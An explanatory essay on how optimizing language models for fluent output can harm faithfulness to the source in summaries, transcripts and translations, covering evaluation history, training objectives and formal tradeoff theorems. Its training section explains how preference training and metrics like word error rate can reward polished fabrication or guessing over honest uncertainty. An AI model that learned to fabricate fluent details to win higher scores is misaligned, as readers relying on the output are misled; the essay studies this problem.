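# When optimizing for fluent output degrades faithfulness to the source

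## What fluency and faithfulness mean, and how text systems are trained

Programs that summarize, transcribe or translate turn something a person wrote or said into a text that stands in for it. Most people who use that text never check it against the original, and often they can't, because the original is in a language they don't read or is two hours of audio. They need the text to convey the original's content, which researchers call faithfulness, and they also want it to read well, which researchers call fluency.

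Language models, the programs behind most such tools today, rarely write clumsy prose, but they are less reliably faithful to the source. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team tested its previous translation model on 5,000 samples of real-world text. It found at least one accuracy error in 56.0% of the outputs, and omissions or additions in 21.2%. Language models rather than people appear to have marked the errors, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The team adds that such errors are seldom easy to notice in a fluent text.

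### One source, four outputs

Take a short news item as the source, meaning the document, recording or foreign-language text that the output must represent:

> The council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge for repairs from March. The closure depends on state funding, which the state has not yet approved.

| Output | Fluent? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| On Tuesday the council voted 5–4 to close the Mill Road bridge for repairs from March, but the state has yet to approve the funding. | Yes | Yes |
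| The council on Tuesday by 5 against 4 has voted the closing from March of Mill Road bridge for repairing; of state funding, on which depends the closing, is not yet the approval. | No | Yes |
| The council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge for repairs from March. | Yes | No: the funding is missing |
| After engineers found cracks in its supports, the council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge for repairs from March, though the state has yet to approve the funding. | Yes | No: the engineers and the cracks are made up |

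Someone who sees only the outputs will mark down exactly one of them, and that one is faithful.

Fluency is how grammatical, smooth and easy to follow the output is, and readers can judge it without seeing the source. Translation researchers often use a stricter standard, naturalness, which means resemblance to text that people originally wrote in the target language. Faithfulness is how far the output conveys what the source conveys and nothing else, so judging it always requires comparing the two. Translation researchers usually call it accuracy or adequacy.

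An output can fall short of its source by omission, leaving out or blurring something, or by fabrication, including something the source does not support. Many papers call fabrication "hallucination". Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, count an output as unfaithful if it contains any stretch of words the source does not support. They follow *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) in separating "intrinsic" errors, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. A vote of 6–3 would be an intrinsic error, while the cracks are an extrinsic one.

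That definition misses failures caused by omission. The version without the funding passes because it contains nothing unsupported, yet its readers will expect the bridge to be closed in March. It would also pass a test of entailment, the relation between two texts when the second must be true if the first is, and many automatic measures of faithfulness are based on entailment. Faithfulness here therefore rules out both unsupported content and omissions like this one.

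Faithfulness also differs from factuality, which is truth about the world. Suppose the reporter got the count wrong and the real vote was 6–3. A summary that says 5–4 is still faithful to the source, though false, and silently correcting the figure would make it unfaithful. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the starker example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, a model that answers "Paris" is unfaithful, even though the Games did take place there.

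Fabrications can be true by luck or because the system drew on background knowledge, so engineers may really have found cracks. Estimates of how often this happens differ. Li and colleagues cite work in which more than half of the unsupported names and other entities in summaries were factual, whereas *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* reports that most of the hallucinations it examined were false as well as unfaithful. Li and colleagues point out that true additions can be useful background. That is a fair point about summaries for general readers, but a weak reason to add to a witness statement, which is valuable because it is the witness's own account.

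### What each task allows

A summary has to leave things out, so a judge of summaries must decide which omissions mislead. In the bridge story, omitting the weekday would do little harm, but omitting the funding would mislead readers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) judges a summary by how faithfully it conveys the original to someone who can read only the summary. Whether a system copies or rephrases the source affects both fluency and faithfulness. An extractive summary copies the source's wording, which leaves little room for fabrication but can make the summary disjointed. An abstractive summary rephrases the source, so it can read well but can also introduce errors.

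A verbatim transcript must not leave anything out. If a witness said "I didn't, I mean, I don't think I saw him," changing it to "I didn't see him" makes the sentence more fluent but turns a doubt into a denial. Speech is full of false starts, so a faithful transcript will often read badly. Making it more fluent than the original speech is an error, unless the client has asked for a cleaned-up version.

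Faithfulness is harder to define in translation, because languages require speakers to mark different things. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) give the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett." The natural English is "My teacher is nice," which loses the fact that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps the fact but sounds odd. Japanese honorifics, which encode the social relation between speakers, pose the same problem on a larger scale. Flamich and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, accuracy and naturalness must trade off in nearly every practical case. Translators have long allowed for some of these differences. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) accepted that a translator may supply a pronoun's gender from context, or drop a detail that the target language does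 not require and the reader will understand anyway.

### Two scores, then one

The habit of scoring the two qualities separately also took shape in Carroll's experiment, which ALPAC (1966), a US advisory committee on machine translation, printed in its report. Carroll took three human and three machine translations of a Russian book on cybernetics and had 36 people rate sentences on two nine-point scales. One scale measured intelligibility. The other measured fidelity indirectly. Raters read the translation, then the original (or a trusted English version of it), and scored how much the original added or corrected. A low score meant that the translation had already conveyed the content, while a 9 meant that the original changed or reversed the meaning.

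Averaged over whole translations, the two scales agreed almost perfectly. Carroll concluded that intelligibility ratings alone were enough for practical purposes, but advised checking fidelity too, in case a particular translator or program was prone to error. One sentence shows why. Its trusted version said that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The published human translation was "each machine is far from being called an automaton," which is good English but means something else. Raters who didn't know Russian gave it 8.33 for intelligibility and 5.67 on the fidelity scale, where lower is better. One machine translation, "by far not every machine is called automatic machine," scored lower for intelligibility, at 7.00, but much better for fidelity, at 2.00.

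In the 1990s, the US defense research agency DARPA kept the two-part design and called the parts adequacy and fluency. In *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993), nine English speakers checked, fragment by fragment, how much of a human translation's content appeared in each system's output. They separately rated how well formed the output's sentences were. On the five-point version of each test, checking adequacy took 11 minutes a passage, while rating fluency took four.

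Evaluators later made less use of the distinction between adequacy and fluency. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, noticed that judges' scores for the two rose and fell together, and suspected that people could not really tell them apart. They tried asking judges to rank translations from best to worst instead. WMT, the field's annual evaluation campaign, adopted ranking and later switched to a single score from 0 to 100. According to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), that score was for adequacy.

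The campaign began using a more detailed scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in 2021. Annotators mark each error and label its kind, such as accuracy or fluency, and its severity. But *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) describes how researchers commonly add the penalties into one number. The 2026 campaign used a simpler scheme that grades errors only as minor or major. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in that release, and the category field is empty for all of them, so the labels do not show whether a system lost points for awkward wording or for false content. Some researchers want the old division back, and in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) have professional translators score accuracy and fluency separately.

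This history matters for training as well as grading, because developers now train systems on scores. If a single score combines fluency and faithfulness, a system can raise it by improving either one.

### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, written θ, to make the actual next tokens more probable. For a text of tokens y₁ to y_T, training maximizes

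$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where y_{<t} stands for everything before position t. This amounts to practice in resembling existing prose, so it builds fluency directly. The formula contains no source to be faithful to.

Supervised fine-tuning brings one in. The developers collect pairs of a source x and an example output y, usually written by a person, and train the model to imitate the examples by minimizing

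$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},x)\right].$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average, here over the dataset D. Stiennon and colleagues object that this target does not distinguish an important error, like a made-up fact, from an unimportant one, like the choice between synonyms. For example, suppose the example summary has "Tuesday" and the model splits its probability evenly between "Tuesday" and "Thursday". The loss at that word is −log 0.5, about 0.69. The loss is the same if the summary has "close" and the model splits its probability evenly between "close" and "shut".

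They also note that the model has to imitate bad examples along with good ones. If journalists wrote the example summaries and added causes from their own knowledge, the model learns to supply causes whether or not the source states any.

Preference training replaces imitation with choice. People see two outputs for the same source and pick the better one. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries of Reddit posts, those choices train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score r. Its loss is

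$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_0,y_1,i)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i)-r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right].$$

Here y_i is the summary the person preferred, θ now stands for the reward model's parameters, and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that the person prefers y_i is 50%. If y_i scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. The data record which summary the person preferred, but not why. A rater who rejects a clumsy summary after carefully checking it against the source produces the same data as one who rejects it without opening the source.

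Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_{\phi}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The two π terms are the probabilities that the model in training (with parameters φ) and the starting model assign to the summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering. It also keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are meaningful.

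The penalty offers no particular protection against fabrication, though, because it measures distance from the starting model and not from the source. Suppose the starting model produces a certain fabricated summary 20% of the time and an accurate one 0.1% of the time (both unrealistically large probabilities). Raising the fabricated summary to 40% incurs a penalty of 0.69β, while raising the accurate one to 40% incurs a penalty of about 6β.

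Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Mathematically, the best possible model under the drift-penalized reward is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. One can turn that relation around and read the reward off the two models' probabilities. Putting the result into the pairwise loss gives

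$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

with y_w the chosen output, y_l the rejected one and π_ref the starting model. Training raises the chosen output's probability relative to the rejected one's. If the raters had a weakness for polished fabrication, DPO inherits it as surely as a reward model would.

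Developers can also reward fluency on purpose. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's translation team used supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on several scores at once. Most of the scores concern translation quality, but one comes from a language model instructed to penalize passages that do not sound like a native speaker's, unless the source itself is unnatural.

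### The question

We can ask two questions about whether each of these steps encourages fluent fabrication, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The first is whether the training signal favors the bridge summary with the invented cracks over the clumsy but accurate one. The second is whether the model fabricates more on the same sources after the step than before it.

A target can fail the first test while the model passes the second, because the model can also learn to write a third summary that is both fluent and faithful, which a decent rater should prefer to the other two. Stiennon and colleagues' raters did score the preference-trained summaries higher on accuracy as well as on coherence. Whether this happens depends largely on whether the model can write such a summary, and on whether the people or programs doing the scoring can tell it from the fluent but unfaithful one.

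## Theory: the limit on being both accurate and natural

A developer can fix a badly chosen training target, but not a conflict between accuracy and naturalness. If no system could be fully accurate and fully natural at once, then past some point any gain in one would reduce the other, however careful the raters were. Mathematicians have proved such a limit, first for restoring damaged images and then for translation. The proof is sound, but it uses an unusual meaning of "natural" and has less to do with fabrication than one might expect.

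### Restoring damaged images

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2018) studies programs that remove noise from images or enlarge small ones. Such a program receives a damaged image y and returns a guess x̂ at the original x. The damage has destroyed information, so several originals could have produced the same y.

A program gets two scores, distortion and perceptual quality. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between the program's guess and the original image, on any measure that equals zero when the two are the same. Perceptual quality depends on the distance between the probability distribution of all the images the program produces and that of natural images, so it doesn't involve comparing a guess with its original.

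This distance has a concrete meaning. Suppose a critic sees one image, which is equally likely to be natural or the program's work, and has to say which it is. The best possible critic is right with probability

$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X}) + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions, where the critic can do no better than chance, to 1 for distributions with no overlap, where the critic is always right.

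Blau and Michaeli give two examples of why a program that minimizes distortion can produce unnatural images. If distortion is squared error, the best guess is the average of all the originals that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. Averaging sharp images produces a blurry one, which looks unnatural because most natural images are not blurry.

If the measure treats every guess except the exact original as equally wrong, the best guess is the single most probable original, which is always a clean image. One experiment tested this on pictures of handwritten digits mixed with blank squares. One picture in eleven was blank, while each particular digit picture had a probability of only 1 in 59,400. Under heavy noise, the blank was often the most probable original, so blanks came to dominate the restored images. Each blank was a valid member of the collection, but blanks appeared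 more often in the restored images than in the originals.

Blau and Michaeli define P(D) as the smallest distance from natural images that any program can reach while keeping its average distortion at or below D. They prove that P(D) never rises as D grows, and that for most standard distances it is convex, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then levels off. This holds for every measure of distortion, so changing the measure does not remove the limit, although they found the tradeoff milder for measures that capture what an image shows. When they plotted 16 image enlargement programs, none combined low distortion with high perceptual quality.

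A program can make its outputs fully realistic without more than doubling the minimum squared error. It can pick its guess at random from the originals that could have produced y, in proportion to their probability given y. Its outputs, taken together, then have exactly the distribution of natural images, and its squared error is exactly twice the minimum.

The precise curve stayed open until *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021), which solved it for squared error and one standard distance between distributions. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the formula as

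$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\big)^2.$$

D* is the lowest possible error, P* is the lowest-error program's distance from natural images, and P is the distance we are willing to allow. Reducing the distance from P* to P raises the minimum error from D* to D* + (P* − P)², so closing half of the gap adds only a quarter as much error as closing all of it.

### From images to translation

A translator isn't restoring anything, since the source and the output are in different languages. Flamich and colleagues therefore rebuild the definitions. They describe a translation system as Q_{y|x}, the probability that it gives each translation y when the source is x. A function Δ measures how badly a candidate translation yᶜ misses the meaning of the source x, of a trusted reference translation yʳ, or of both. Accuracy is the negative of its expected value:

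$$A(Q_{y|x}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y^r\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{y^c\sim Q_{y|x}}\big[\Delta(x, y^r, y^c)\big].$$

For naturalness, pool the system's translations of all the sources it receives, and call the resulting distribution Q_y. Let R_y be the distribution of ordinary text in the target language. Then

$$N(Q_{y|x}) = -\,D(Q_y, R_y),$$

where D is a distance that equals zero only if the two distributions are identical. A perfectly natural system scores zero, and no critic could tell its pooled output from ordinary text.

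Perfect naturalness is easy to reach on its own. A program that ignores its input and returns a random passage of ordinary English has it, and is useless. What we want to know is how accurate a system can be while staying natural, so Flamich and colleagues define

$$A(N) = \max_{Q_{y|x}} A(Q_{y|x}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad -D(Q_y, R_y)\ \ge\ N,$$

the best accuracy available to any system whose naturalness is at least N. Their theorem has two parts:

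1. A(N) never increases as N increases.
2. If D is convex in its first argument, A(N) is concave.

Convexity here means that if we mix two output distributions, the mixture's distance from ordinary text is at most the average of their distances, weighted in the same proportions. Total variation and most of the usual alternatives have this property.

The first part holds because every system that meets a strict naturalness requirement also meets a looser one. Raising N can remove systems from the set to choose from but never add any, so it can't improve the best achievable accuracy.

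The second part mixes two systems, the most accurate at naturalness N₀ and the most accurate at N₁. For each source, a third system flips a weighted coin to choose which of the two to use. Its accuracy is the weighted average of theirs, because accuracy is an expectation. Its naturalness is at least the weighted average of N₀ and N₁, because D is convex. The best possible system at that averaged level must be at least as accurate as this one, so the curve never falls below the straight line between the two points, which means it is concave.

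The proof does not depend on facts about language, so it covers every accuracy measure, including ones not yet invented. Flamich and colleagues therefore call it more general than a related result by Lim and colleagues (2024). For the same reason, the theorem does not show how steep the tradeoff curve is. Flamich and colleagues expect a mild tradeoff between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and a sharper one between German and Japanese.

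The theorem shows that the curve never increases and is concave, but this doesn't establish a tradeoff. A flat line meets both conditions, and it would mean that the most accurate system could also be perfectly natural. Concavity means that once the curve starts to fall, it keeps falling at least as fast. Showing that it falls at all requires a further argument about R_y.

### The teacher example with numbers

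We can use the German sentence about the nice teacher to calculate the conflict, with numbers invented for illustration. Suppose a system translates only two words, "Lehrer" (a male teacher) and "Lehrerin" (a female one), which appear equally often. This leaves out the use of "Lehrer" for teachers in general. In ordinary English, teachers are called "teacher" 96% of the time, "male teacher" 2% of the time and "female teacher" 2% of the time. A translation scores 1 for accuracy if it specifies the correct sex, 0.5 if it just says "teacher", and 0 if it specifies the wrong sex.

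A system that always marks the sex correctly has an accuracy of 1.0. Half of its outputs are "male teacher" and half are "female teacher". Their total variation distance from ordinary English is half the sum of the differences in frequency, or (0.96 + 0.48 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.96.

A system that matches ordinary English exactly has to output "teacher" 96% of the time. At best, the marked forms it uses the other 4% of the time are all correct, which gives it an accuracy of 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.52.

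If a system stays within distance d of ordinary English, it must use plain "teacher" at least 0.96 − d of the time. Each plain use loses half a point, so accuracy can't exceed 1 − 0.5(0.96 − d), which is 0.52 + 0.5d. A system that never marks the wrong sex and marks men and women equally often reaches this limit.

| System | Accuracy | Distance from ordinary English | How often the best critic is right |
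|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the source and draws a phrase from ordinary English | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Matches ordinary English, with every marked form correct | 0.52 | 0 | 50% |
| Always says "teacher" | 0.50 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Marks the sex correctly half of the time | 0.75 | 0.46 | 73% |
| Always marks the sex correctly | 1.00 | 0.96 | 98% |

The tradeoff here is severe and linear. The theorem allows a linear tradeoff, so the steep losses that Flamich and colleagues warn of at the extremes are typical of tradeoff curves but not guaranteed.

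The system that always outputs "teacher" is less accurate than the second system in the table, and also less natural, because English speakers do sometimes mention a teacher's sex. Its developers could improve both scores at once because it is below the curve, and the theorem rules this out only for systems already on it. Blau and Michaeli saw the same pattern in image programs, whose accuracy and realism could rise together far from the limit but moved in opposite directions near it. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* reports that in translation competitions in 2023 and 2024, one system beat the other on both adequacy and fluency in 67% to 74% of system pairs, depending on the language pair and year.

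If a model fabricates more after some training step, the theorem doesn't prove that the step had to have this effect. We would first have to know that the model was already as accurate as any system of its naturalness could be. Nobody can compute A(N) exactly for real text. Flamich and colleagues call the direct optimization hopeless and approximate the curve by picking the best of many sampled translations. They show that this method makes the achievable region look larger than it is.

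### Whole outputs and single sentences

In the first section, a reader could judge fluency in a single text, but naturalness in the theorem depends on how often a system produces each sentence. "My female teacher is nice" is a possible English sentence. A system that produced it once in fifty mentions of a teacher would match the invented English above, but one that produced it every second time would not. Flamich and colleagues state that their theory does not define naturalness for a single sentence, and that many translations are both perfectly accurate and fluent.

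A reader of one translated letter may therefore never see the conflict. It shows up across many translations, much as the blanks did across many restored digits.

Raters judge sentences one at a time, and researchers average the scores. Flamich and colleagues try to fit this practice into their theory by arguing that the average roughly estimates a distance between distributions, provided that the scores are penalties and that ordinary text has an average penalty of zero.

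Penalties can't be negative, so if ordinary text averages zero, every phrase that occurs in it must score zero, including "female teacher". The system that always marks the sex would then be perfectly natural as well as perfectly accurate, and the conflict in the toy case would vanish. This is possible because a distance of this kind can be zero for two different distributions, whereas the case for a strict tradeoff needs a distance that is zero only for identical ones. With sentence-by-sentence scores, a conflict remains only if accuracy sometimes requires wording that raters would mark down. That may well happen with Japanese honorifics, but it has to be found in the data because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

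*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) blurs this distinction. It cites the theorem as proof that adequacy and fluency "genuinely trade off", but its own fluency scores come from errors that annotators marked in individual translations.

### Choosing what counts as ordinary text

The curve falls unless the most accurate system possible is also perfectly natural. By definition, that system is perfectly natural only if its pooled output equals R_y, the standard of ordinary text. We could remove the tradeoff by choosing R_y to equal that output, but in the toy case this would mean declaring English that says "female teacher" half of the time to be ordinary English.

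Flamich and colleagues reject a standard of naturalness, R_y, that depends on the source language. Natural English would then be one thing when translating from German and another when translating from Japanese, which they consider absurd. If R_y is fixed without reference to the source language, the most accurate system would match it exactly only by coincidence, so there is a tradeoff between accuracy and naturalness in nearly every practical case.

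This demand is reasonable for style, since readers of a translated novel usually want English that an English novelist might have written. But a distribution over texts covers what people write about as well as how they write. Accurate translations of Bavarian newspapers mention Bavarian towns far more often than ordinary English newspapers do. A critic could spot the translations from the place names alone, and under the theorem all of those names count toward unnaturalness. To reach a distance of zero, the system would have to replace some of the Bavarian towns with places that English newspapers mention more often, which would make the translations inaccurate.

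Some of the conflict that the theorem guarantees is over subject matter, which has nothing to do with how well the text reads. Hardly anyone would call a translation unnatural because it mentions Augsburg, for example. Flamich and colleagues let the user choose the standard, R_y, and suggest different standards for different domains, which helps. But the closer the standard comes to "English about the things that Bavarian newspapers cover", the more it depends on the source.

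Flamich and colleagues prove a second theorem, extending one by Blau and Michaeli, for the case where existing human translations are the standard. Whenever some sources have more than one human translation, optimizing an accuracy measure alone cannot be relied on to produce natural output, whichever measure is used. Even if the most accurate system matches human translations for one mix of sources, it may stop matching them after a small change in the mix.

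The most accurate system picks the best translation for each source separately, whatever the mix of sources. To match human translators under every mix, it would have to use each translation of each source as often as they do. But it can spread its choices over several translations only if they tie for best. In that case, other systems that favor one of the tied translations are just as accurate but don't match the human translators.

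This result shows that maximizing accuracy doesn't guarantee naturalness, but it doesn't rule out having both. Suppose the accuracy measure gives full marks to every translation that a competent human would produce. A system that produced each of those translations as often as humans do would be perfectly accurate, and its output would have the same distribution as human translations.

### Omission or fabrication

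In the teacher example, the natural system fails by leaving out information, and it adds nothing false. A developer who worried only about made-up content would see no problem with its output.

Differences between languages could equally have the opposite effect. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", and English speakers seldom write about a particular person for long without choosing one. A system translating a Turkish sentence about a teacher will sound most natural if it picks "he" or "she", but if the context doesn't indicate the teacher's sex, the system has made that detail up.

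Whether pursuing naturalness leads a system to omit or add details depends on how the accurate output would differ from R_y. A system gains naturalness by omitting details where ordinary text in the target language has less detail than the source, and by adding details where ordinary text has more. The theorem is the same in both cases because Δ measures all departures from the source on one scale. If a developer set Δ to penalize fabrication a hundred times as heavily as omission, A(N) would still never increase with N, but different systems would be best along the curve, and their errors would mostly be omissions.

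In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) link lost information to fabrication more directly by studying how widely a program's errors spread when it restores damaged images. The damage creates some uncertainty that no method can remove, and they prove that the errors of a perfectly realistic program have at least twice that uncertainty. Their standard of realism is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's because, for each damaged image, the program's outputs must vary just as the possible originals do.

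The original and a realistic guess can be thought of as two independent draws from the same set of possibilities. The guess is as sharp and detailed as the original, but its details are often different. When Cohen and colleagues had programs fill in missing parts of images, the more realistic output contained more invented detail.

If the damage destroys no information, the unavoidable uncertainty is zero, and twice that amount is also zero. A translator usually has the complete source, so this argument gives no reason for a translation system to invent things, except where the target language requires a detail that the source doesn't contain.

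### Transcripts and summaries

The proof about A(N) holds for any task with a source and an output, so the curve has the same general shape for transcripts and summaries. Whether the curve falls, and what is lost when it does, depends on the standard used for ordinary text.

If the standard for naturalness is how people actually talk, an exact transcript of a clear recording, false starts included, is both perfectly accurate and perfectly natural. Accuracy and naturalness conflict when the standard is edited prose, as with the hesitant witness in the first section.

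A poor recording is more like a damaged image. Suppose the noise makes "fifteen" and "fifty" equally likely. A careful typist would write "[unclear]", which is honest but doesn't read like ordinary speech. A transcript that reads naturally has to pick one of the numbers, and it will be wrong half the time. Yet if accuracy is measured by word error rate, the usual score for transcripts, guessing is more accurate on average than writing "[unclear]", because a wrong word and a missing word each count as one error. Under that measure, fabricating a number improves both accuracy and naturalness.

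Engineers have already applied this theory to cleaning up audio, a step that often comes before transcription. *Rethinking Training Targets, Architectures and Data Quality for Universal Speech Enhancement* (2026) aims to reduce invented sound by looking for the least distortion at a given level of realism. One model first estimates the average of the clean recordings that could have produced the noisy one, and a second moves that estimate toward realistic speech while changing it as little as possible. Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *PASE* that programs that generate clean speech can produce the wrong words when the noise is severe. A transcriber working from such audio could copy every word correctly and still misquote the speaker. This work measures how natural the audio sounds, so a proof about the text of transcripts would need its own standard of naturalness.

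The closest formal result for summaries relates accuracy to length and has no term for how well the summary reads. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, prove a lower limit on how short a summary can be for a given amount of distortion. In their small worked example, summaries at most a quarter as long as the text have an average distortion of at least 0.75. This minimum falls to 0.25 at half the length and to zero at three-quarters. Arda and Yener describe the theoretical limits of summarizers as largely unexplored.

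We can still apply Flamich and colleagues' definitions with journalists' summaries as the standard. Suppose 30% of those summaries give a cause for the event, often from the journalist's own knowledge, but only 10% of the source articles contain one. A system that sees only the article and matches the journalists' habits must give a cause in 30% of its summaries. At least 20% of its summaries will then give a cause that the source doesn't support, like the cracks in the Mill Road bridge.

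Here a system has to fabricate to sound natural because of the examples that set the standard. If the developers use only summaries that stick to their sources, about 10% or fewer will give a cause, and a system can match that rate without making anything up.

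## Text samples: how fluency and faithfulness vary together

The theorem doesn't show how steep the tradeoff is, so researchers have to measure it in real text. They can score many translations for accuracy and fluency and see whether the scores rise together, but the result depends on which translations they compare.

*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) explains why judges' scores for accuracy and fluency tend to rise and fall together, as Callison-Burch and colleagues noticed in 2007, even though it seems that a translator must choose between the two. Easy sources tend to get translations that score well on both, and hard sources get translations that score badly on both, so the scores rise together when we pool translations of many sources. Among the translations of any one source, the more accurate ones can still be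 less fluent. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

One of their examples is the sentence "I issued you a refund of the book," which competition systems translated into German in eight different ways. Here are four of them. Each score starts at 25 and loses 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
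| Ich habe Ihnen das Buch zurückerstattet. | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The first translation uses "gave", which is less exact than "issued". The last uses the exact verb, but in a past tense that Germans mostly keep for formal writing. None of the eight got full marks for both fluency and faithfulness, and the two scores correlate at about −0.76.

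The customer would understand much the same thing from all four translations. Some of the differences in score may also be noise. The third and fourth translations use the same verb, and the third has a fractional accuracy score only because several systems submitted that sentence and raters scored the identical copies differently.

The more important examples from the same data are translations that omitted or invented content and scored higher for fluency than for accuracy. One source describes a charity in Ghana and ends, "Communities gain the knowledge to embed and support their own development." A translation that dropped this sentence scored 25 for fluency and 19 for accuracy, while one that kept it scored 22 and 25. In a passage about a distant galaxy named Himiko, one system's translation described a relationship between Himiko and the "Himiko monasteries", which do not exist. Raters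 gave that translation 22.9 for fluency and 0 for accuracy.

Lim and colleagues examined accuracy and fluency ratings for translations by competition systems (11,219 sources) and trainee translators (1,079 sources), with about ten translations of each source. In both collections, accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated for most sources. When they pooled the translations across sources, the correlation became positive for the competition systems (0.39) but remained negative for the trainees (−0.09). They suspect that this is because so many of the trainees' sentences had full marks.

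### Why equally probable translations trade off

They also measured both qualities without raters, using a translation model's probabilities. For fluency they used p(y), the probability of the translation y as a sentence in the target language, with no source given. For accuracy they used p(x|y), the probability that the model would produce the source x if it translated y back. The model is less likely to recover the whole source from a translation that has lost part of it.

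Bayes' rule connects these two quantities to p(y|x), the probability of the translation given the source:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log p(x\mid y) + \log p(y) = \log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x).$$

For a single source, log p(x) is fixed. Suppose a translator is choosing among several good candidates that are equally probable given the source, so that log p(y|x) is the same for all of them. The right-hand side is then a constant, c, and

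$$\log p(x\mid y) = c - \log p(y).$$

For a single source, each one-unit gain in fluency lowers accuracy by exactly one unit. Across many sources, log p(x) varies, so fluency and accuracy can rise together.

Real candidates are only roughly equal in probability given the source. Given the English sentence, the model makes the first refund translation about 85 times as probable as the last, which is still a small difference compared with the factor of about 1.2 million in p(y). The model's estimates also don't quite satisfy Bayes' rule. The value of log p(x) calculated from each translation's numbers should always be the same, but the first, third and fourth translations in the table give −56.5, −58.0 and −61.7.

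The derivation compares only candidates of equal quality, and selecting by quality can create a tradeoff by itself. Suppose two independent coin flips decide whether a translation is accurate and whether it is fluent. If we discard every translation that is neither, half of the remaining accurate translations are fluent, while all of the inaccurate ones are. Accuracy and fluency are now negatively correlated, though neither affects the other.

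In a simulation by Lim and colleagues that used lists of numbers instead of sentences, selection explained only part of the tradeoff. The tradeoff was strongest among the most probable tenth of candidates, but in every version except the simplest, most sources showed it even when all candidates were included.

As predicted, fluency and faithfulness probabilities in real translations traded off for most sources but correlated positively, at 0.63 to 0.69, when the sources were pooled. Sentence length probably inflates the pooled correlations, because longer sentences have lower probabilities on both measures.

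The derivation does not seem to explain the tradeoff in human ratings, though. If it did, the sources with the sharpest tradeoff in probabilities should also have the sharpest tradeoff in ratings. But the two were almost uncorrelated, at 0.003 for the trainees and 0.022 for the competition systems. p(x|y) was also no better than p(y|x) at predicting raters' accuracy scores.

### Comparing whole systems

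Flamich and colleagues tested their theory on systems from the 2024 WMT translation competition. To estimate the best possible tradeoff between accuracy and naturalness in English-to-German translation, they had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 translations of each sentence. They scored accuracy with two automatic measures and naturalness by the probability that another language model, Gemma 2, assigned to the German text. Then they picked the best translation of each sentence under many weightings of accuracy and naturalness, from almost entirely one to almost entirely the other.

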